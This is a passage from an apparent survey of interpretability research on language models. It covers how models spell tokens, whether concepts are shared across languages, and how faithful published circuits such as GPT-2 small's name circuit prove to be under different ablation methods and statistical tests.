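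They tested this by splitting words like "eating" into pieces and ablating only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read at the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while ablating random MLP outputs made little difference. This test is partly circular, because they removed the outputs that point towards the word and then looked for the word. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how often the model could name a country's capital when the country's name was split in two. It was correct 88% of the time without ablation, 74% after ablating random MLP outputs, and 41% after ablating the ones that matched the country.

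Busigin and Pinter argue that the model does not retrieve a separate entry for each word. They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by a factor between 0 and 4. The similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. They reason that a lookup would produce a sudden step. But they scaled the MLP's output, and a stored vector would also appear gradually if it were scaled this way after being retrieved. Testing whether the retrieval itself is all-or-nothing would require varying the MLP's input.

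The two accounts are also more similar than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which the model combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve it in more than one layer. Some knowledge of particular words seems necessary, because a fully general rule would represent nonwords as readily as real words, and the classifier clearly distinguished the two. But the model doesn't have to store that knowledge as one entry per word. In the arithmetic studies, it was similarly difficult to tell whether a model was looking up answers in a table or calculating them.

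### Spelling in the embeddings

Combining tokens into words doesn't give the model the words' letters. The obvious place to look for a token's spelling is its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell tokens from their embeddings alone and tested it on tokens it had not seen. The models they studied included GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-Large, which was trained to fill in missing words.

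The network might do well because it had learned to spell "dog" and the test contained "dogs", so the researchers repeated the experiment after removing similar tokens from the training set. The table gives the share of test tokens that the network spelled entirely correctly.

| Removed from the training set | RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test tokens | 31.8% | 32.9% |
| Also the 20 tokens most similar to each test token | 18.2% | 17.9% |
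| Also all other forms of the same word | 17.7% | 16.5% |

The network spelled no words correctly when it was given random vectors instead of embeddings, so the embeddings do contain information about spelling. The often-quoted figure of a third of the vocabulary spelled correctly depends partly on similar words, and about a sixth is a safer estimate without them.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, studied the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter at all. Their classifiers had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 93.7 for GPT-J's embeddings and 84.3 for GPT-2's, compared with about 50 for random vectors.

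They also investigated how a model could learn this without seeing letters. The letters in rare tokens were at least as easy to predict as those in common ones, which is evidence against the idea that the model memorises the spelling of frequent words from text where they appear letter by letter. The model could also infer some letters from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs, so a model that recognises adverbs can often guess the letter. Classifiers that received only information about grammar and types of name scored up to 61.2, so this information explains a small part of the 93.7.

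The third possibility is that the same word reaches the model in different pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for " dictionary" after a space, but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this has over 200 different tokenizations in a large corpus. Knowing the letters would help a model connect them. To test this, they trained simple word-embedding models on text in which they randomly varied how words were split. Varying the splits for 5% of the words raised the score from 63.2 to 66.0, but varying them for half the words lowered it to 62.3. The effect is small and the models were not transformers, so this is only weak evidence about language models.

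### Spelling a token out

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) studied how models write out the letters of a token. After three examples such as "hello : h e l l o", four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters had to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%, but the comparison is rough because each model had its own list of tokens. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later position but stayed above 70% up to the fifth.

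To see whether the letters come from the embedding, the researchers trained a classifier for each letter position. In every model except Amber, the classifiers identified the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy dropped with each later letter and fell further behind the model's own spelling. Amber's embeddings revealed little even about the first letter.

This can be consistent with the high scores for GPT-J, because the classifiers there only had to detect a letter somewhere in the token, and an embedding can encode which letters a token contains much better than it encodes their order. The classifiers in the 2025 study had fewer than 20,000 training tokens for most models. Itzhak and Levy found that such probes improve with more data, so the embeddings may contain somewhat more information than the classifiers detected.

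Hiraoka and Inui next applied their classifiers to each layer, at the position just before the letter to be written. After "token : t o", for example, they tried to read "k" from the vector at "o". In all four models, accuracy rose sharply at some layer, which they call the *breakthrough*. By the last layers, it was close to the model's own accuracy. In LLaMA3-8B, the breakthrough came a little under halfway through the layers. In three of the four models, attention to the original token was also highest at the breakthrough layer.

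The researchers conclude that models reconstruct the later letters in the middle and upper layers. The match with attention also allows a simpler explanation: the model could have worked out the spelling earlier, at the token itself, and the breakthrough may mark when the letter reaches the position where it is used. The vector at "o" can't contain anything specific to "token" until attention brings it there. Deciding between the two explanations would require patching experiments on the token's own position, like those that separated the word from its pieces.

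### Counting characters and counting letters

Some tasks depend on how many characters a text contains, regardless of which characters they are. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word would no longer fit, so it has to know how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

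The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line and represents the total as a point on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of activation space. The curve resembles the helix that other models use to represent numbers. Different features are active along different stretches of it, and Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, the neurons in an animal's brain that fire at particular locations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which is one of several geometric steps that help the model predict the line break accurately. A follow-up on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, also found features that peak at certain positions in the line and fade on either side. It reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks, and that automatically generated descriptions of these features often miss their role in counting.

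To keep track of line length, a model needs only each token's length. But to count the r's in "strawberry", it has to find every r, including repeated ones, and add them up. Information that a token contains an r doesn't give the count, because it is the same for one r as for three. So a model can break lines accurately and still miscount letters.

The spelling results suggest that such mistakes could begin when a model retrieves letters from the embedding. When a model spells out a word, it retrieves one letter at a time and can use the letters already written to help find the next. To give a number straight away, it needs all the letters at once, and the later ones are the hardest to read from the embedding. Hiraoka and Inui cite earlier work in which models that could spell whole tokens often failed to name the letter at a given position, and they expect similar trouble with reversing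 a word or inserting a letter. But they didn't trace letter counting through a model, so a wrong answer could also come from the adding up. Writing the letters out first should help with both steps if the spelling is right, but Amber would misspell about four in ten tokens before it started counting.

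## How far languages share representations inside a model

A model that answers in both French and Chinese could use separate machinery for each language or the same internal representations for both. Some machinery clearly serves more than one language, such as the attention head that carries a subject's grammatical number in both English and Spanish. The form a word's meaning takes inside the model is less clear. When Llama 2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers seem to favour the English word "flower", although the prompt contains no English. Researchers call the language that a model's intermediate activations appear to favour its *latent language*.

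People often describe such results by saying that models "think in English", but this can mean at least three things:

| Claim | What happens between "fleur" and the Chinese word |
|---|---|
| English pivot | The model translates "fleur" into the English word "flower", then translates that into Chinese |
| Neutral concepts | The model represents the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language, then expresses it in Chinese |
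| English-leaning concepts | The model uses a shared concept, but its representation lies closer to "flower" than to the French or Chinese word |

French and Chinese share a representation in all three cases, so evidence of sharing is not enough to distinguish the cases. The cases differ in how the shared representation relates to English.

### English words in Llama 2's middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese 0.13%. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents. This let them use the logit lens at the last position to compare the probabilities of the two words at every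 layer.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the results fell into three phases:

| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Probability spread almost evenly over the vocabulary |
| 41–70 | A few likely tokens, with the English word ahead of the Chinese one |
| 71–80 | A few likely tokens, with the Chinese word ahead |

The course was similar in the smaller models, and also when the models had to supply the missing word in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

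Wendler and colleagues prefer the claim about English-leaning concepts, although this pattern looks like an English pivot. Their main evidence is *token energy*, a measure of how closely the residual stream lines up with the vectors for output tokens. It stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one. Much of the vector in the middle layers therefore points in directions that have little effect on the logits. That part can hold information about the context or the target language that the logit lens can't detect. On their account, the first phase builds a representation of the input, the second works with concepts, and the third turns the concept into a word. English words lie closest to the concepts because the model saw so much English in training.

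The softmax function can also turn a small difference in logits into a large difference in probability. If a vector gave "flower" a logit of 12 and the Chinese word a logit of 9, "flower" would be about 20 times as likely. The English phase therefore shows that the representation is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, but not that it is mostly English.

The lean toward English also depends on the task and the tokenizer. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. In most other languages English still rose first, though less clearly than in the other tasks. The researchers suspect Chinese differed because all its test words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

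For Llama 2, these results count against strictly language-neutral concepts. They are weaker evidence against a pivot, because the logit lens only reads activations and can't show how the model uses them.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out. They ran Llama 2 7B on one prompt that translates "book" from German into Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from the "book" run into the "lemon" run, one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

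| Layer | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the early layers, the copied vector contains nothing specific to the translation, so the model still follows its own prompt. By layer 12, the vector contains the output language but not yet the concept, so the model takes Italian from the patch and "lemon" from its own prompt. In later layers, the vector contains both the language and the concept.

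At the last token, the model determines the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues suggest that a function vector may encode the language. The order probably depends on the task, since parallel work they cite found the opposite order when models recall facts.

To change the concept but keep the output language, they patched activations at the word being translated. They took the activations at the German word for "book" and inserted them at the French word for "lemon", from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model output the Chinese word for "book". Starting later did not have this effect, presumably because information about the original word had already reached the last token.

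So patching can change either the concept or the output language alone. This doesn't prove that German and French share concepts. The model could have one concept for the German word, another for the French word, and a separate translation procedure for every pair of languages. The German vector would then have activated the German-to-Chinese procedure.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

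To test this possibility, Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for "book" from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input words. They inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a shared concept c and a part lₖ that is specific to language k. The average is then

(1/5) · Σ (c + lₖ) = c + (1/5) · Σ lₖ

Averaging keeps the concept at full strength but mixes the language-specific parts. If each language had its own unrelated vector for "book", the average would mix five vectors, and a procedure for any one pair of languages should have trouble using it.

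Averaging vectors from several languages made the right Chinese word more likely than using a vector from a single language did. Averaging over different prompts with the same languages brought no such gain, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages. However, one of the five input words was already Chinese, which may have helped the model answer in Chinese.

The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. They also had the models write definitions of averaged concepts. Llama 2 7B's definitions matched dictionary definitions about as well as those it wrote from an ordinary prompt, or slightly better.

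This is strong evidence against fully separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't show how closely the shared concept is tied to English. Averaging would work just as well if the model converted every word for "book" into a representation of the English word. The result is therefore consistent with all three claims.

The concepts were also very simple. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that are hard to translate, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (roughly, the feeling of being alone in the woods). They acknowledge that language and concept may be entangled in subtler ways.

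### The opposite of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together, these features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

Other parts of the graph are specific to a language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe early features that indicate the output language after an opening quotation mark. They found similar features in their own models, though not on every prompt. This separation of concept and output language resembles the patching results from Llama 2.

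Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Anthropic concludes that sharing increases with scale, although a comparison of two models is limited evidence for a general trend.

The features in the middle of the graph respond to all three languages. This fits neutral or English-leaning concepts better than an English pivot, which would require the French and Chinese prompts to activate features specific to English words.

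### How the training mix affects sharing

If the lean towards English comes from the training data, training on other data should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama with two models trained on much more Japanese: Swallow, which received additional training in Japanese, and LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese. On tasks with Japanese answers, Llama's middle layers favoured English, while Swallow's gave Japanese words noticeable probability. In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared from the middle layers when the whole task was in Japanese. Neither an English pivot nor a lean towards English can therefore be a general property of language models.

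In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models so that they could control the mix of languages in the training data. Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the data, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. The researchers also trained another model without any English.

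They then trained *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages:

multilingual score = −(Σ pₗ · log pₗ) / log 5

Here pₗ is language l's share of the text samples on which the feature is active. A feature that responds only to French scores 0. One that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

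In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Sharing doesn't require English, so an English pivot can't be the general explanation for it.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. This claim goes further than their evidence, which comes mostly from small models of one design. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, but their four-layer models did not. A high score also doesn't prove that a feature represents a concept, since a feature that responds to numbers or punctuation could be active in all five languages.

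Attribution graphs for prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" showed groups of middle-layer features that responded to several languages. The circuits for determiners, such as "the", were mostly language-specific.

In the last layers, a few features are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. The researchers zeroed these features for one language and added those for another. The right word in the new language then ranked much higher, although making it the top prediction usually required further changes. Dominant languages had fewer such features, which suggests that English acts as a default when nothing signals another language. This bias would affect how the model chooses its output language, not the concepts themselves.

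The training mix still affected how close the languages were. As the share of English in the training data rose, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages grew from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%, so English was not the natural centre of these models. These results support the claim about English-leaning concepts only as a matter of degree.

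Shared concepts also don't guarantee equal performance. Even the model trained on balanced data did worse in Arabic than in English. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the layers up to layer 3 had to reassemble. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a weaker language, the late layers changed most. The disadvantage seems to arise mostly in the early layers that process input words and the late layers that produce output, rather than in the shared middle layers.

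### When probes disagree about the latent language

Many claims about latent language rely on the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, September 2026) compared the logit lens with two other methods on the same activations, using up to 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and up to 27 languages.

- The *tuned lens* is a logit lens that first adjusts each layer's vector with a trained transformation, so that it better predicts the final layer.
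- A clustering method ignores output words. At each layer it models where the activations for each language lie, then estimates which language's cluster a new vector belongs to.

The two methods gave systematically different results. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the clustering method did. The gap was especially large for moderately multilingual models, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models in the study, both methods assigned little probability to English, but the clustering method often assigned the most to a language that was neither English nor the language of the question. When the researchers followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, the two methods seldom agreed on the most likely language at any stage.

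Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is right, because nobody can observe the latent language directly. Each method also has a bias. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, so it may replace signs of English with the output language, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clustering method learns from text in each language, so it is well suited to recognising the input language, and it may partly detect differences in script or tokenization.

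The results can be compatible, because a vector can lie among other vectors from French text and still give "flower" a higher logit than "fleur". The claim that models use English as a pivot loses much of its support, since its evidence depends on one way of reading activations. The claim that concepts lean toward English holds in a narrower form, which is that English words are the easiest to read from the middle layers of some models. The evidence for shared concepts is less affected, because the patching experiments tested the effects of an activation without needing to assign it a language. Bayazit and colleagues did not test such interventions.

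Research on programming languages has a similar problem, as different studies identify C-like languages, Go or Python as the pivot. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, found no universal centre in three code models after correcting for code length and for the vectors' tendency to all point in similar directions. Python and Ruby were the best intermediates for matching English descriptions to code, while many languages worked well for matching code to code. The researchers imposed the intermediate step, so these results don't show that the models use one.

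### What a second language does to English concepts

The experiments on latent language treat English as a fixed point of comparison. In *Double Trouble* (August 2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos tested whether English concepts stay the same when a model also learns another language. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

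They then measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts. For example, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" closer to "red" and an English-only model might place it closer to "white". If x is a model's vector for a concept and u the direction of a contrast in the same model, then for models A and B

disagreement = average of |x_A · u_A − x_B · u_B| over all concepts

They subtracted from this the average disagreement between English-only models with different random seeds. A value of 0 means that learning another language made no more difference than chance variation in training. The table gives the median across the eight languages.

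| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

All four values are positive, so neither the amount of English nor the choice of documents explains the whole difference. The difference was largest, on average, in the middle layers, where Harrasse and colleagues had found the most sharing. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

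The controls don't fully separate the effect of longer training from the effect of seeing less English. The bilingual model was trained for twice as long as the English-only model when the amount of English was equal, and on half as much English when total training was equal. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would help, but none of the four comparisons does this. The researchers also trained only one model for each bilingual condition, and the uncertainty for some languages is large.

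Before comparing two models, the researchers rotated one model's activation space to match the other's. The average disagreement was 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to token embeddings or to later activations. The two results had to be the same because a rotation changes x and u in the same way, leaving x · u unchanged. A more flexible transformation, which can change these products, gave an average disagreement of 0.580.

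The change appeared smaller when the researchers compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours in the two models. The difference beyond seed variation averaged only 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across comparisons. A second language may therefore shift concepts along particular contrasts while leaving their closest associations mostly intact.

If the shifts are real, they count against strictly neutral concepts, because a concept independent of every language should not move when the model learns another language. They are compatible with shared concepts that every training language helps to shape. They don't show whether such concepts lean towards English, and they make that comparison less clear, since "English" in a bilingual model may already be influenced by the other language. The study measured only internal representations, so it is still unknown whether these shifts affect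 what the models write.

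## How complete the published circuits proved to be

With every other head mean-ablated, the name circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference. Later tests give several reasons, starting with the score itself, to doubt that the circuit explains 87% of what the model does on this task.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the name circuit with small changes to the method:

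| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

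The last change can change the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The choice between ablating heads or edges matters because the name circuit also specifies which heads feed which others. Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those outside the circuit, which Bayat Makou and colleagues warn can make a circuit look better than it is. Ablating edges tests the original hypothesis more closely, and in that test the circuit alone typically produced a much stronger preference for the right name than the full model does.

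The docstring circuit was just as sensitive. When edges were ablated, it scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Keeping its heads only at the specified positions lowered the score, so the heads probably contribute at other positions too.

A third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation it got 0% of answers right, and so did the model with everything ablated. The replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33%, the same as guessing. The circuit was proposed only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute that proposal.

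Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only information about token positions. Because this information is the same for every input of a given length, resample ablation preserves it and zero ablation destroys it. The correct circuit therefore includes the connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three automated search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they used the same ablation that defined it. For the name task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to find the parts that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation to find the parts that choose between the names.

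### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the full model about half the time (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
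- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain no edge that matters as little as the edges on a random path added to it.

These tests covered two circuits in compiled models and four in trained models. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
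| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail completely despite the small difference. Passing the equivalence or independence test may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

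The weaker tests compare each published circuit with random ones. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The published circuits are therefore far better than random ones, even though most fail the strict tests.

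Some circuits also contain many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 50% of the year circuit's edges and about 20% of the name circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

The original criteria are themselves flawed. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* presents incomplete circuits that become complete when components are removed. This is possible partly because the completeness criterion only covers damage to the circuit's own components, so a smaller circuit has fewer comparisons to pass. The paper also reports that a faithful, complete and minimal circuit can contain a smaller one that meets all three criteria.

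### Failures on individual prompts

A circuit can score well on average while scoring far too high on some prompts and far too low on others. In the retest by Miller and colleagues, the middle half of the name circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and scores on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores probably come from prompts on which the model barely prefers either name, because the percentage is then calculated by dividing by a number close to zero.

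In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They drew a million random pairs of a task prompt and a corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the two outputs for each pair. For the name and docstring circuits, the worst pairs had divergences more than five standard deviations above the mean. The year circuit did best, with much smaller divergences on its worst pairs.

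These prompts came from the same templates as the rest, so the failures don't require unusual inputs. But each result also depends on the corrupted prompt that supplied the replacement activations, and some of the worst cases may be due to an unlucky choice of corrupted prompt.

### Do circuits make the model's mistakes?

The average also combines many prompts that the model gets right with a few that it gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, separated these two groups and counted how often a circuit chose the same answer as the model. In the name task, where they compared only the logits of the two names, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts.

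The table gives the results of testing the original circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit under mean ablation. One of the discovery methods, Edge Pruning, learns which edges it can remove while keeping the model's output the same.

| Name circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
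| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution patching | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit gives the right answer on most prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would score 100% and 0% in the last two columns, and the original circuit's scores are much closer to those than to the scores a copy of GPT-2 small would get.

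These results also depend on the type of ablation. Under resample ablation, the original circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on the other prompts fell to 91.2%. None of these name circuits reproduced more than 51.4% of errors, about the rate expected from choosing between the two names at random.

All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution, so they did not inherently favor correct answers. However, the model erred on only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement with the model on prompts the model answered correctly fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

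Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Gemma-2 2B wrongly answered 38.4% of the multiple-choice science questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

The docstring results were more varied. The original circuit gave the model's answer on 77.1% of the prompts the model got right and 35.8% of those it got wrong. Resample ablation nearly closed this gap, mainly because agreement on correct prompts dropped to 47.2%. A 500-edge circuit found by edge attribution patching matched the model slightly more often on its errors (69.4%) than on its correct answers (65.6%), so circuits don't always reproduce errors less reliably.

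### Close decisions

Models may make most of their mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits. The circuit could then miss these errors simply because even a small disturbance can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly and whose gap between the two answers' logits was the same size to within 0.1.

For the original name circuit, matching hardly changed the gap between correct prompts and errors. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. Close decisions explained much more of the gap on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. On an easier set of questions, circuits in Gemma-2 2B still had gaps of 15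 to 21 percentage points, even with 5 to 20% of the edges.

### Putting the mistakes back

If the name circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because it omits heads that cause them, restoring those heads should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 additions, each restoring one head at one kind of position, such as the right name or the last token. They selected 63 and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

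| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Agreement on correct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original heads plus 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| Original heads plus random additions of the same structure | 17.3–41.3% | Not reported |
| Original heads with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

Given the controls, the selected additions probably don't work just by making the circuit larger or more likely to choose the repeated name. With these additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but stopped agreeing with the model on 106 prompts that the model answered correctly. That is a net gain of only 31 prompts out of 26,000, so overall agreement would barely distinguish the two circuits.

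The additions helped less under resample ablation, where they raised error reproduction from 40.9% to 60.9%. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the researchers' limit of 0.5.

The researchers then traced the causes of the 137 recovered errors. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the correct next word is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher. The object, here "bone", should be irrelevant, but information from it often caused the mistake. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object with what they would have taken from "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed undid 68 of these corrections, so the object affects how well these heads steer attention away from the repeated name.

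Another cause is in the first layer, where five heads change the representation of the correct name. This makes the name movers less likely to retrieve that name and the negative name movers more likely to retrieve it. Restoring only this change to the name movers' keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object matters. GPT-2 small failed 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave away "the keys" and 19 of 255 with other objects. They counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, even if it wasn't a name, so these rates aren't comparable with the 884 errors above. The sparse autoencoder feature that best distinguished failures responds to encryption keys. Removing it did not improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature predicts these failures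 but doesn't seem to cause them.

### What single patches miss

In the invented Louvre example at the start, restoring one head's clean output raised the logit difference by 6, but corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 4. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference an *interaction effect*:

interaction = effect of noising − effect of denoising = 4 − 6 = −2

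The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It would be zero if later layers simply added up the contributions. A negative value means the component matters less when the rest of the model receives the clean prompt.

In the real name circuit, denoising head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. Each method underrates different heads:

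| Heads | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 12 | 1 |
| Four backup heads that behave like name movers | 15–128 | 4–12 |
| Nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 2–26 | 19–139 |

Keeping only the 26 heads that rank highest by denoising would drop all but one of the heads that detect the repeated name. The outputs of these detecting heads help only when the S-inhibition heads and name movers can use them, and restoring one detecting head in a prompt with three different names has little effect.

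The two rankings agree more when the prompts are more similar. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the correlation was 0.996. For the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three different names. But the swapped prompt still repeats a name, so that version of the test ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three-name prompts was 0.15.

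Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because without the circuit these heads push the model towards the wrong name. The effects of the circuit and of the other heads therefore can't simply be added to get the effect of the whole model.

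Faithfulness doesn't measure how much the intact model relies on a circuit, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure called *kill*, which divides the effect of ablating the circuit by the effect of ablating every component under study. For the figures above, kill is 4.75/3.68, or about 1.3. A value above 1 suggests that the remaining components don't behave neutrally once the circuit is ablated.

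### How faithful is faithful enough?

Automated methods can produce circuits of any size, so researchers have to choose a target. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, sets the minimum at 80%, which gives circuits with 10% of one model's components and 20% of another's.

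Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how much this choice matters for the name task. He trained one copy of GPT-2 small further with ordinary training and another with *adversarial* training, which makes the model resist small disturbances to its token embeddings. Both versions still got over 99% of the prompts right. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges were needed.

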